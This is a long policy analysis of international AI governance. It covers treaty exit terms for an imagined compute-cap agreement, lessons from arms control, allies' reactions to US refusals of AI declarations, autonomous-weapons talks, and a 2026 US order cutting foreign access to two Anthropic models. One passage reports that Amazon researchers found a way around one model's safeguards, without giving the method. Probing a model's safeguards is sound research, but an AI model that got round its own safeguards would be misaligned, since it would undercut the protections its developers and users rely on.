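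Partners can also gain influence without joining the AI race. Chatham House thinks energy may be the main bottleneck for AI by 2030, which would help the Gulf states, where power is cheap, and Canada, Sweden and Finland, where a cool climate lowers data centres' energy demand. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) suggests that technically skilled middle powers could certify AI systems and mediate between great powers that cannot verify each other's claims. A country that wants influence over safety rules should try these routes first, because joining the race would add risk that its influence would then have to offset.

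### Leaving an AI agreement

How much warning partners get of a withdrawal depends on the agreement's text. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined the exit terms of older agreements on weapons and the environment. These terms mainly regulate how a single state may leave, and none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. The table gives the terms of several of these agreements and of NATO's treaty, which Finke did not cover.

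| Treaty | Notice | Must the state give a reason? | States that have given notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years | No | Japan |
| North Atlantic Treaty, 1949 | 1 year | No | None |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 3 months | Yes | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | Yes | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 3 months | Yes | None |
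| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 1 year, after the first 3 years | No | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | 12 months | Yes | None |

(Finke's appendix lists six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Article X of the treaty says three.)

Treaties that require a reason for withdrawal usually require the departing state to name "extraordinary events" that have endangered its supreme interests. Other members can dispute the reason, but the requirement rarely stops a state from leaving. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying that it needed defences against terrorists and rogue states. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still do not recognise its exit.

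Finke then designs exit terms for an imagined AI treaty in which the NATO countries and China cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. The cap would hold for five years while a new organisation worked out when it would be safe to raise it. If members could not agree by then, they could extend the treaty for two more years or end it. A state could give four months' notice and leave early because of extraordinary events.

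The four-month notice period is based on the time it takes to build a data centre. Finke imagines a country outside the treaty that has been well behind but obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit, and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. A member that gave notice when construction began would be free of the limit by the time the outsider could use its chips, and so could stay ahead. The notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. Finke notes that it might need to change if construction speeds up, or if members find a reliable way to anticipate an outsider's build-up.

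This reasoning does much more to protect members that might want to leave than those that want the treaty to last. Four months is enough for partners to hold an emergency summit and offer the leader concessions, but not to build much. Even the fastest planned data centre of a gigawatt or more will take 12 months. Meanwhile, companies in the departing country could order equipment and prepare their training runs to start at full speed on the day the cap lifts. Finke raises this problem for treaties with a fixed end date, and it applies equally to a notice period. A longer notice period would give partners more time, but a leader afraid of being overtaken might then refuse to sign, or cheat.

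Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no country outside the treaty had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. This adds to the case against rival frontier programmes, because a partner that built one and stayed outside the treaty would give the leader a reason to insist on a withdrawal clause, and later perhaps an excuse to use it.

Countries cannot avoid these questions by leaving withdrawal out of the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a state may not withdraw from a treaty that does not mention withdrawal unless the members intended to allow it or the treaty's nature implies such a right. Such a treaty would bind the leader tightly on paper, so there is good reason to doubt that the leader would join.

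None of this applies to most of the AI texts that governments have signed, which are non-binding declarations. They have no exit clauses because they create no duties. A government can ignore a declaration the next day, or leave its name on it for years while doing the opposite. Partners may not learn that the government has changed its mind until it declines to sign the next declaration, and even then they cannot be sure when the change happened. A government that gradually abandons a declaration may avoid the loss of cooperation that Schmidt found after treaty exits. It can also return easily, since a new president can endorse a declaration without the Senate's consent.

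### Lessons from weapons agreements

Restraint agreements have a long history outside AI, mostly in weapons. Wasil and colleagues compared five arrangements for technologies with both peaceful and military uses: nuclear inspections, the American–Russian treaties on strategic weapons, the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and sensitive technology. They conclude that inspection powers are essential. Chemical weapons inspectors, for example, can arrive at 12 hours' notice, and the government cannot refuse them.

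Inspectors cannot punish what they find, however. Syria went on using chemical weapons after it joined the convention in 2013. The organisation suspended some of Syria's rights, and Russia vetoed action in the UN Security Council. An AI agreement that relied on the Security Council for enforcement would have the same weakness, since the members most worth inspecting would be the United States and China, and both hold vetoes.

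The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 is the closest of these cases to a leading power's withdrawal. Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Inspectors confirmed that Iran kept to the limits at first, but it complied less and less as the sanctions tightened, even though Russia, China and others still supported the deal. The Kyoto Protocol's members could carry on without the United States because it did not penalise them for doing so, whereas its sanctions on Iran removed the benefit that had made restraint worthwhile. The United States could do something similar to an AI agreement by cutting chip supplies to countries that stayed in.

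Partners would sometimes be better off if a difficult member left. The Wassenaar Arrangement requires unanimous decisions and has no procedure for expelling members. Russia has used its membership to block updates to the lists of controlled goods, so other members have had to coordinate new controls outside the arrangement. A leading power that stayed in an AI agreement in order to weaken it could do more damage than one that left, particularly if the rules had to be updated for new models.

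*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. The researchers it covers mostly agree on where the comparison fails. Nuclear weapons need rare physical materials, while AI is partly software. Private companies lead AI development, which moves much faster than international institutions. There has also been no shared experience of AI like Hiroshima to persuade governments that the danger is real. Many of these researchers therefore propose controlling AI chips as governments control uranium, but chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and a thief who copies a trained model no longer needs the chips that trained it.

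Hatz still finds the analogy useful, partly because its failures are informative. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. Partners could react the same way to an AI treaty that froze the current ranking, even if the leading power sincerely cared about safety. The plan also shows that governments will discuss very radical ideas just after a technological shock, which is some encouragement to people drafting AI treaties that look unrealistic today.

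The review includes little on what a nuclear protector owes its allies, which is the part of nuclear history closest to the position of Japan or Germany. The works it covers on strategy mainly concern deterrence and competition between rivals, and those on institutions mainly concern inspection.

In this literature, sharing safety knowledge has better prospects than agreeing to restraint. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other initiatives fail, and recommends bringing Chinese experts into existing forums as a first step. This is plausible for published research, which helps everyone and reveals little, but close technical cooperation is harder. A study of American nuclear safety assistance to Russia and China, one of the works Hatz reviews, found that countries need a high degree of trust to share complex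 safety technology, because doing so can expose their secrets. A partner that loses confidence in Washington might therefore keep reading American safety reports but refuse to give American engineers access to its systems.

### Where the contrast breaks down

Assured access to the leader's models resembles a security guarantee in most of the ways that matter to a partner. The leader can favour one country over another, the partner depends on the leader in an emergency, and doubt that the leader will provide access gives the partner a reason to pay for a substitute. The earlier insurance formula still applies if *p* is the chance that a partner urgently needs a model, *r* the chance that the leader supplies it and *L* the partner's loss from going without.

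Satellite navigation is the best precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, while Russia revived one and China built another. Europe wanted the industry and the contracts, but it also built its very expensive system partly because even a friendly supplier could cut off the service. Woodward and Rogoyski expect promises about AI to be even less credible, because the companies that own the models have obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

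The United States can also vary how much AI access each partner gets, much as it sells its F-35 fighter on better terms to closer friends. *Against Comparative Advantage* describes reports that the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the Japanese government during a visit that selected Japanese banks would get access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Washington could also give a partner slower service or a smaller usage allowance. It can therefore reward and punish in small steps, whereas a decision about whether to fight for an ally is much closer to all or nothing. Partners would get frequent evidence of how Washington treats them, so their opinion of its reliability should adjust faster than that of an ally whose security guarantee may go untested for decades.

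A partner's access to an AI model could in principle be more secure than any alliance. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the leading power could place a model on secure chips in the partner's own country, where the partner could not copy it and the leading power could not take it back. A security guarantee cannot be handed over in this way because it depends on the protector's continued willingness to fight. But the hardware would have to satisfy both sides, which will take time, and a model loses value quickly if nobody updates it.

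Deterrence is less exclusive than it appears in the first table, which is why Olson and Zeckhauser treated it as a collective good. Trump's threat to defend only allies that spend enough on defence is an attempt to make it exclusive, but geography limits how far this can work. American troops defending Lithuania would also make an attack on Latvia riskier. Ireland, which is not in NATO, is safer because its neighbours are members.

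Agreements on restraint can likewise offer benefits only to members. The nuclear and chemical weapons agencies help members with peaceful uses of the technology, which gives governments a reason to stay. Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, propose a joint safety project that would publish its safety findings for everyone but let member states jointly own its commercially valuable inventions or license them cheaply. Ho and colleagues worry that countries would otherwise free-ride and spend too little on AI safety.

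Restraint may also need deterrence. *The Closing Window* argues that states must expect others to detect violations and respond, in extreme cases by using force to disrupt a project. A partner could not carry out such a threat against a great power, so it would again depend on the leader's willingness to act. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a regime based on such threats would probably be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms keep changing what a state needs to build dangerous AI.

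The most likely bargain between a leader and its partners mixes these promises, with the leader supplying advanced models and the partners agreeing not to build their own. It resembles the nuclear bargain with South Korea, which gave up its weapons programme and kept American protection. It would have the same weakness, because if Washington cut off the models, partners would lose their reward for holding back just when they had most reason to build their own.

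## What partners signed after the United States stepped back on AI

Since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, America's partners have usually supported AI texts that Washington would not. But most of these texts required very little of them, and support fell sharply when governments had to endorse detailed principles for their own armed forces.

The United States did not leave a treaty in any of these cases. It came closest to withdrawing when it stopped supporting two projects it had backed: its own declaration on military AI and the International AI Safety Report. In the other disputes, it declined to endorse a text, opposed a new UN process, or stayed in the talks but refused to go further. Unlike a withdrawal, these refusals left partners roughly where they were, because they did not take away existing support.

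| Forum | What the United States did | What partners did | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris AI summit, February 2025 | Declined to sign the closing statement | About 60 countries signed, but Britain declined | Refusal of a new text |
| Network of AI safety institutes, 2025 | Stayed in | Dropped "safety" from the network's name | None |
| American declaration on military AI | Suspended its own work on it | Kept working in other forums | Withdrawal |
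| UN resolution on military AI, October 2025 | Voted against it, then missed the talks it set up | The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored it | Opposition to a new process |
| A Coruña summit, February 2026 | Declined to endorse, after endorsing two earlier texts | 35 of 85 countries endorsed, down from about 60 | Refusal to renew |
| International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | Did not back the second edition | 29 countries backed it | Withdrawal |
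| UN scientific panel, February 2026 | Voted against the appointments | 117 countries voted in favour | Opposition to a new body |
| New Delhi AI summit, February 2026 | Endorsed the declaration | More than 80 countries endorsed it | None |
| Weapons convention, November 2026 | Stayed in and resisted binding rules | Accepted a weak mandate | Refusal to go further |

### Paris, the safety report and the UN panel

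The Paris statement called for open, inclusive and ethical AI and had no legal force. France, Germany, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India and China all signed it. Britain was the only major ally to join the United States in refusing to sign, which makes it the most likely case of an ally accommodating Washington. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security, though it might have said the same if it had wanted to please Trump. But Britain later endorsed the A Coruña document and welcomed the UN panel, both against American wishes, so if it was accommodating Washington in Paris, it did not do so for long.

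Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the first of these summits, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. Washington supported the first full edition in January 2025 but not the second, a year later. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU still each nominated an adviser, and more than 100 experts contributed. A report like this is the easiest kind of cooperation to continue after a government withdraws. It reviews existing research, and independent experts control its content, so American scientists can take part whatever their government thinks. The report would suffer much more if American companies stopped publishing their test results.

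The United States fought harder against the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members publish a yearly review of the evidence. When the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, the American delegate demanded a recorded vote and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

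Ukraine's delegate said it abstained because it objected to the Russian nominee, who it said had close ties to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Ukraine supported the panel itself and joined an EU statement welcoming it, as did Australia, Canada, Israel, Norway and South Korea. Joining that statement is hard to reconcile with abstaining to avoid offending the United States, although Ukraine needs American help more than almost any other country.

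Another 72 UN members did not vote. Some may have wanted to stay out of the dispute, though others were probably just absent.

Governments that voted for the panel did not necessarily want limits on AI, and they could support both the panel and the UN's dialogue on AI without accepting any rules. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, stressed fair inclusion and the benefits of the technology. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. The panel's first report, presented at the dialogue, made no policy recommendations because the panel's co-chairs thought these would politicise the evidence.

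The United States had objected to the dialogue too, but it sent a White House adviser, who talked about AI adoption and economic growth. The dialogue may not last, since the General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

### Where Washington still takes part

The United States endorsed the declaration of the AI summit in New Delhi, along with China and Britain, within weeks of its refusal in Spain and its vote against the panel. The declaration dealt mainly with spreading the benefits of AI, and its initiatives were voluntary. The Trump administration can evidently accept a shared text on AI that has many signatories and few demands, so partners have a way to keep it involved if they are willing to leave out the parts it dislikes.

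Partners appear to have already given up the word "safety" to preserve the substance of their cooperation in the network of AI safety institutes. The Biden administration convened the network in San Francisco in November 2024. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by the end of the year the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American centre remained a member. Britain may not have needed persuading to accept the network's new name, since it had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name ten months earlier.

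The partners had good reason to keep the American centre in the network. Tanner and colleagues report that in May 2026 it announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. No other member has the same influence over those companies. If the partners had insisted on the old name and the Americans had left, the partners would have lost their best link to the models they most want to test.

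The G7 may have made a similar trade. In May 2026 its members updated the Hiroshima process reporting framework, which goes with their 2023 code for AI developers. A month later, the leaders met in Évian, France, and none of the texts from their summit mentioned the process. They did agree on measures to protect children online, including AI systems suited to a user's age. It is unclear whether Washington asked for the omission, and the other leaders may simply have cared more about children's safety and supply chains. The framework still exists, but it is voluntary and so depends on political attention.

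### Why support fell in Spain

The A Coruña document set out 20 principles for military AI. Governments that endorsed it affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and training for operators. They also supported sharing information about national oversight where security allowed.

Uncertainty about transatlantic ties, which delegates mentioned at the time, may explain the low number of endorsements. Waldersee reports another explanation from Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, an adviser to the process, who said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing policies that were more concrete than before.

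Horowitz and Kahn favour the first, arguing that governments unsure of their future standing with Washington find it hard to sign principles that a great power might oppose. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* likewise says there is little doubt that the American and Chinese refusals made other countries more hesitant. However, only the American refusal was new. China had also declined the Seoul document in 2024, which about 60 countries still endorsed, so its refusal cannot explain much of the fall.

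Fear of rivals may also have contributed. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. This fits Afina's explanation, since concrete principles, unlike vague ones, could restrict what a government does.

The General Assembly's vote on the UN panel that same month is a rough test of whether governments were mainly afraid of offending the United States. Relations with Washington were equally uncertain both times. Fear of offending it should have made governments more cautious in New York, where the American delegate objected strongly and insisted on recording every vote, than in Spain, where the United States merely declined to sign. Yet the panel got 117 votes and the military principles got 35 endorsements. This is evidence that the text of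 the principles was the main cause, because appointing 40 experts requires nothing of a country's army.

The comparison is far from perfect. Many more states belong to the UN than attended the summit, and many of the 117 have little to fear from Washington. Different officials may also have made the two decisions. A foreign ministry usually handles a General Assembly vote, while a document on military AI concerns the defence ministry, whose forces may train with American troops and use American equipment. Defence officials could reasonably worry more about a breach with the Pentagon, particularly after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy in January for speeding up military AI (CIGI, *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*).

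Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea all endorsed the document in Spain, so America's main allies did not back away. The countries that withheld endorsement must have been smaller allies and countries outside the alliances. Some of these may have lacked the staff to judge 20 principles, let alone apply them, which would support the second explanation without implying that they opposed the text.

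The next summit, which Kenya will host in Nairobi in April 2027, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, should help show why fewer countries signed. If they objected to the concrete text, a vaguer one should bring many of them back even without the United States. If they held back because of Washington, few should sign until relations improve or the Americans sign.

### Allies that started a process without Washington

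Two American allies, the Netherlands and South Korea, sponsored a UN resolution on military AI that the United States voted against in October 2025. The General Assembly adopted it that December, which led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. The United States did not attend. Russia attended despite also voting no. China, which had voted yes, used the talks to criticise American oversight of AI companies.

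Most of the states at the talks wanted a permanent UN process on military AI. According to Just Security, a resolution to create one would probably pass, but the current American administration would almost certainly not take part. Earlier in 2026, the administration also opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies at the UN Disarmament Commission, so the commission could meet only informally to discuss its working methods.

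South Korea sponsored the resolution even though it was under heavy American pressure over trade and Iran at the time. It probably saw little risk in sponsoring three days of talks. The resolution created no duties for American forces, and nothing suggests that the United States punished either sponsor for it. Allies seem to have judged that the United States would treat dissent over UN procedure much less seriously than dissent over tariffs or warships, and so far they have been right.

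The suspended American declaration was potentially a bigger loss. Washington had itself led the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy and had won considerable support for it from like-minded states. Partners can hold talks without the United States, but they cannot replace a forum where the country with the most advanced military AI explained its own practice.

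### The talks on autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting weapons that strike indiscriminately or cause unnecessary suffering. The convention has 128 parties and five protocols, each covering a type of weapon, but none covers autonomous weapons. It works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision.

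In September 2026, after three years of work, a group of government experts under a Dutch chair agreed on elements for a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. They agreed on a description of the weapons and affirmed the need for control and human judgement. The United States joined the consensus and praised both results. But the final version omitted references to reliability, predictability and traceability, which Brazil said had appeared in every earlier version. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute.

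By then more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), compared with 42 in a joint statement a year earlier. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the more than 70 states as parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a bare majority of the convention's members.

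Reports disagree about where American allies stood. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, which relies on NPR, lists France, Germany and Italy among at least 50 countries demanding a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules, but their own statements in September were milder. The table sorts what allies and close partners said at a preparatory meeting that month, using the machine-generated transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

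| What they wanted from the November conference | Countries |
|---|---|
| A mandate to negotiate | New Zealand, Norway, the Philippines |
| Preferably a mandate to negotiate, but anything that could win consensus | France |
| Progress towards an instrument or governance, with no demand for a negotiating mandate | Germany, Italy, Spain |
| Further work that kept broad support or the major powers involved | Britain, Japan, Singapore, South Korea |

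Some of these governments may have hardened their positions by November, which would reconcile the two accounts. A journalist could also easily report the German phrase "a meaningful instrument" as a demand for binding rules.

Dependence on Washington does not explain the pattern well. The Philippines relies heavily on American protection but still asked for negotiations, and so did Norway, a NATO member that borders Russia. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reported that Belgium, another NATO member, joined six other countries in October to propose 25 days of treaty negotiations in 2027. South Korea and Japan were more cautious, perhaps because they face well-armed neighbours and want to keep their own military options open.

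Singapore gave the most direct argument for caution. It said many would see a binding treaty as the gold standard, but that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states most capable of building these weapons. The Delegation of Japan to the Conference on Disarmament made a related point when it asked for norms that are "both universal and effective". A government can hold this view sincerely, without any wish to please Washington, but acting on it still lets the leading power decide how far everyone else may go.

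On 29 October, a committee of the General Assembly voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations. The United States voted no, along with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). No other NATO member voted against the resolution, and neither did Japan or South Korea. China abstained (The Straits Times, *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*).

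The vote carried little risk, although it looks like a large act of defiance. The committee could only appeal to the weapons convention to start negotiations, and either Russia or the United States could block them there. An ally could therefore vote yes in New York and leave it to another country to block negotiations in Geneva.

### How the November mandate lost its force

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. It objected to letting observers, including the EU and campaign groups, take part in the debate. No other state supported this objection.

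When substantive talks began, members considered a proposal by the committee's chair, Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, to negotiate a protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was scaled back.

| Time | Wording |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
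| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Members have two years to do this work, and the expert group can recommend whether the result should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both judgements are fair, because the convention's members had never before agreed to produce an instrument on these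 weapons, but the mandate guarantees no particular rules and every member will have a veto in 2028.

Løvold, who supports a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States, but the evidence against Russia is much clearer. Russia blocked the agenda, and on the last night it reportedly refused to accept "negotiate" or "prohibitions and restrictions". The American role is harder to determine because the decisive meetings were closed. The United States had said it preferred non-binding guidelines, and it proposed taking five years to write them. It may have been happy to let Russia do the blocking. Allies also benefited, since they could blame Russia for the result and avoid a public argument with the United States.

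Supporters of a treaty can now wait for 2028 or look for another route. An article in Just Security predicted before the September meeting that they would go elsewhere if the group made no progress. Panama has suggested using Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol, although Russia would probably insist on consensus there too. Willing states could also write a treaty outside the convention, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties.

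Those treaties changed the behaviour of many armies, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the landmine ban because of the threat from Russia. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure from the start, and several allies already oppose one. South Korea warned in September that splitting the work between forums would undermine it, so a treaty outside the convention would probably begin without South Korea, and perhaps without Japan and Britain.

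Public opinion has not settled the matter either. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, 94% of British respondents supported one. A month earlier, the British government had asked only for a mandate that could "command broad support".

### What Washington discusses with Beijing

While the United States resisted multilateral texts, it pursued bilateral talks with China. After a summit in September 2026, it announced a dialogue on AI and a line for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but did not say which, and China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control".

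Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement.

These talks matter more to partners than any declaration they could sign among themselves. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the UN panel's first report, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. If the two agreed on real limits and kept to them, every other country would be safer, whether or not it took part in the deal.

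But the partners have no seat in the talks, no text to consult and no way to check compliance. They have to rely on each side's account of a private conversation, and the two accounts differ slightly. The incident line could also leave them out. If an American or Chinese system caused a serious failure in Japan or Germany, the American and Chinese governments might be discussing it before the Japanese or German government knew what had happened. Allies could reasonably ask for regular briefings and a way to report incidents through the same line. They would learn something from the American response about how the United States sees their role.

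Partners also have to worry about what the United States and China might concede to each other in an AI deal. If a deal covered chip exports or military systems that allies depend on, it could revive the fears that Nixon's opening to China caused in Seoul. So far there is no public sign of such a deal.

Bessent's account can also be read more hopefully. The A Coruña document affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, and the September report on autonomous weapons called for control and human judgement. If Washington accepts much the same idea from Beijing, it may object less to the principle than to multilateral bodies, or to putting the principle in writing. The hosts in Nairobi could test this by offering a short text that repeats what Bessent says the two leaders agreed.

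## Whether partners can replace the AI they get from the leader

Partner states can sign an AI declaration without the United States, but they need its permission to use American models. In June 2026 the US government withdrew that permission for two models with immediate effect. It had never guaranteed its allies the use of either model, but some of them had already begun to rely on American AI for their cyber defences.

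### The June cut-off

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix flaws in their software. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it.

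On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its older models stayed available.

Washington justified the order on security grounds. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a senior White House official called it "a last resort" after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger. In later tests, it found that weaker models, including the freely downloadable Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could spot the same software flaws. If that is right, the order kept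 very little from foreigners. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but American government testers also judged Fable 5's safeguards to be very strong.

Washington withdrew access to American AI, not a safety pledge. Governments that had wanted the United States to be more cautious about AI objected to this precaution because it treated their own citizens as the risk.

Britain spent the following weekend lobbying for an exemption. According to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, a source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but this apparently did not earn the country special treatment.

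The order also affected NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos days earlier, after weeks of talks, and it is unclear whether ENISA had started using it. The EU then had to negotiate with the White House rather than Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign members of Glasswing had to wait while Anthropic discussed their access with the government. ENISA, one of the European bodies with the strongest security case for using Mythos 5, began testing it only in September, after a delay of about three months. By then Anthropic had released its successor, Mythos 5.1.

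### What partners said and did

The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, three days after the order. President Emmanuel Macron warned that nobody would buy American models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch", according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for broad access. Canada's Mark Carney compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned about vital systems that depend on a single provider.

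Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that Macron also led talks on a way around the ban. Washington would restore access for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, to help them strengthen their cyber defences (Euronext, carrying a Reuters report). In early July the scheme was still only under discussion, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

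| Response | What partners did | What weakens the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Accommodation | Britain asked for an exemption, G7 leaders discussed a scheme on American terms, and the EU joined Pax Silica while the models were still offline | Asking for access concedes nothing, and the EU had decided to join before the order |
| Hedging | France asked for access and promised more support for its own AI industry | France already backed its own AI companies |
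| Augmentation | The EU opened bidding for large AI computing centres, and Britain had a £500 million fund for its own developers | Both programmes were older than the cut-off |

The table has no row for continuation, because there was no shared commitment for the others to keep going.

France's response is the best example of hedging. Macron pleaded with Trump for access and backed up the appeal with support at home, which the American radio station WOKV called an insurance policy. France was also about to introduce models from Mistral, the leading French AI company, across its civil service. That plan probably predates the order, though, since a government can hardly prepare a project of that size in a week. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, conceded that week that his company did not yet have the best language models (The Next Web).

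Britain's failure to win an exemption weakens the case for accommodation. Concessions are worth making only if they make the leader more likely to help, and in June a close ally was treated the same as everyone else. American officials had indicated that they were more likely to lift the ban for all countries than to exempt one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, and they did lift it for all. Close ties still seem to help outside emergencies, since Britain was able to test an early version of Mythos in April while most governments had no access. But what happened in June matters more to a partner that values AI mainly for emergencies.

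The order probably won't be the last of its kind, whoever is president. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) points out that the Biden administration's rules on AI chips had already put much of eastern Europe in a lower tier than western Europe. Shamir expected the June restrictions to be short and to do little economic harm. Most users could switch to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the order did not cover. But a second American supplier protects a partner only when the US government is in a dispute with one company, not when it restricts access to American AI more broadly. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of its next models to a small group, reportedly at the government's request.

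### Which promises became contracts

The European Commission announced its plan for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training and running models, in February 2025. It expected to choose the sites by the end of that year but did not open bidding until 30 July 2026, seven weeks after the cut-off. It wants private investors to add at least €20 billion to the €10 billion of public money.

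Little of this money is certain. Only about €1 billion was committed when the bidding opened (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*). The EU's own share is meant to reach €5 billion, but the remaining €4 billion depends on a 2028–2034 budget that governments have yet to agree on. A company that builds the first phase would therefore have no guarantee of public money for the second.

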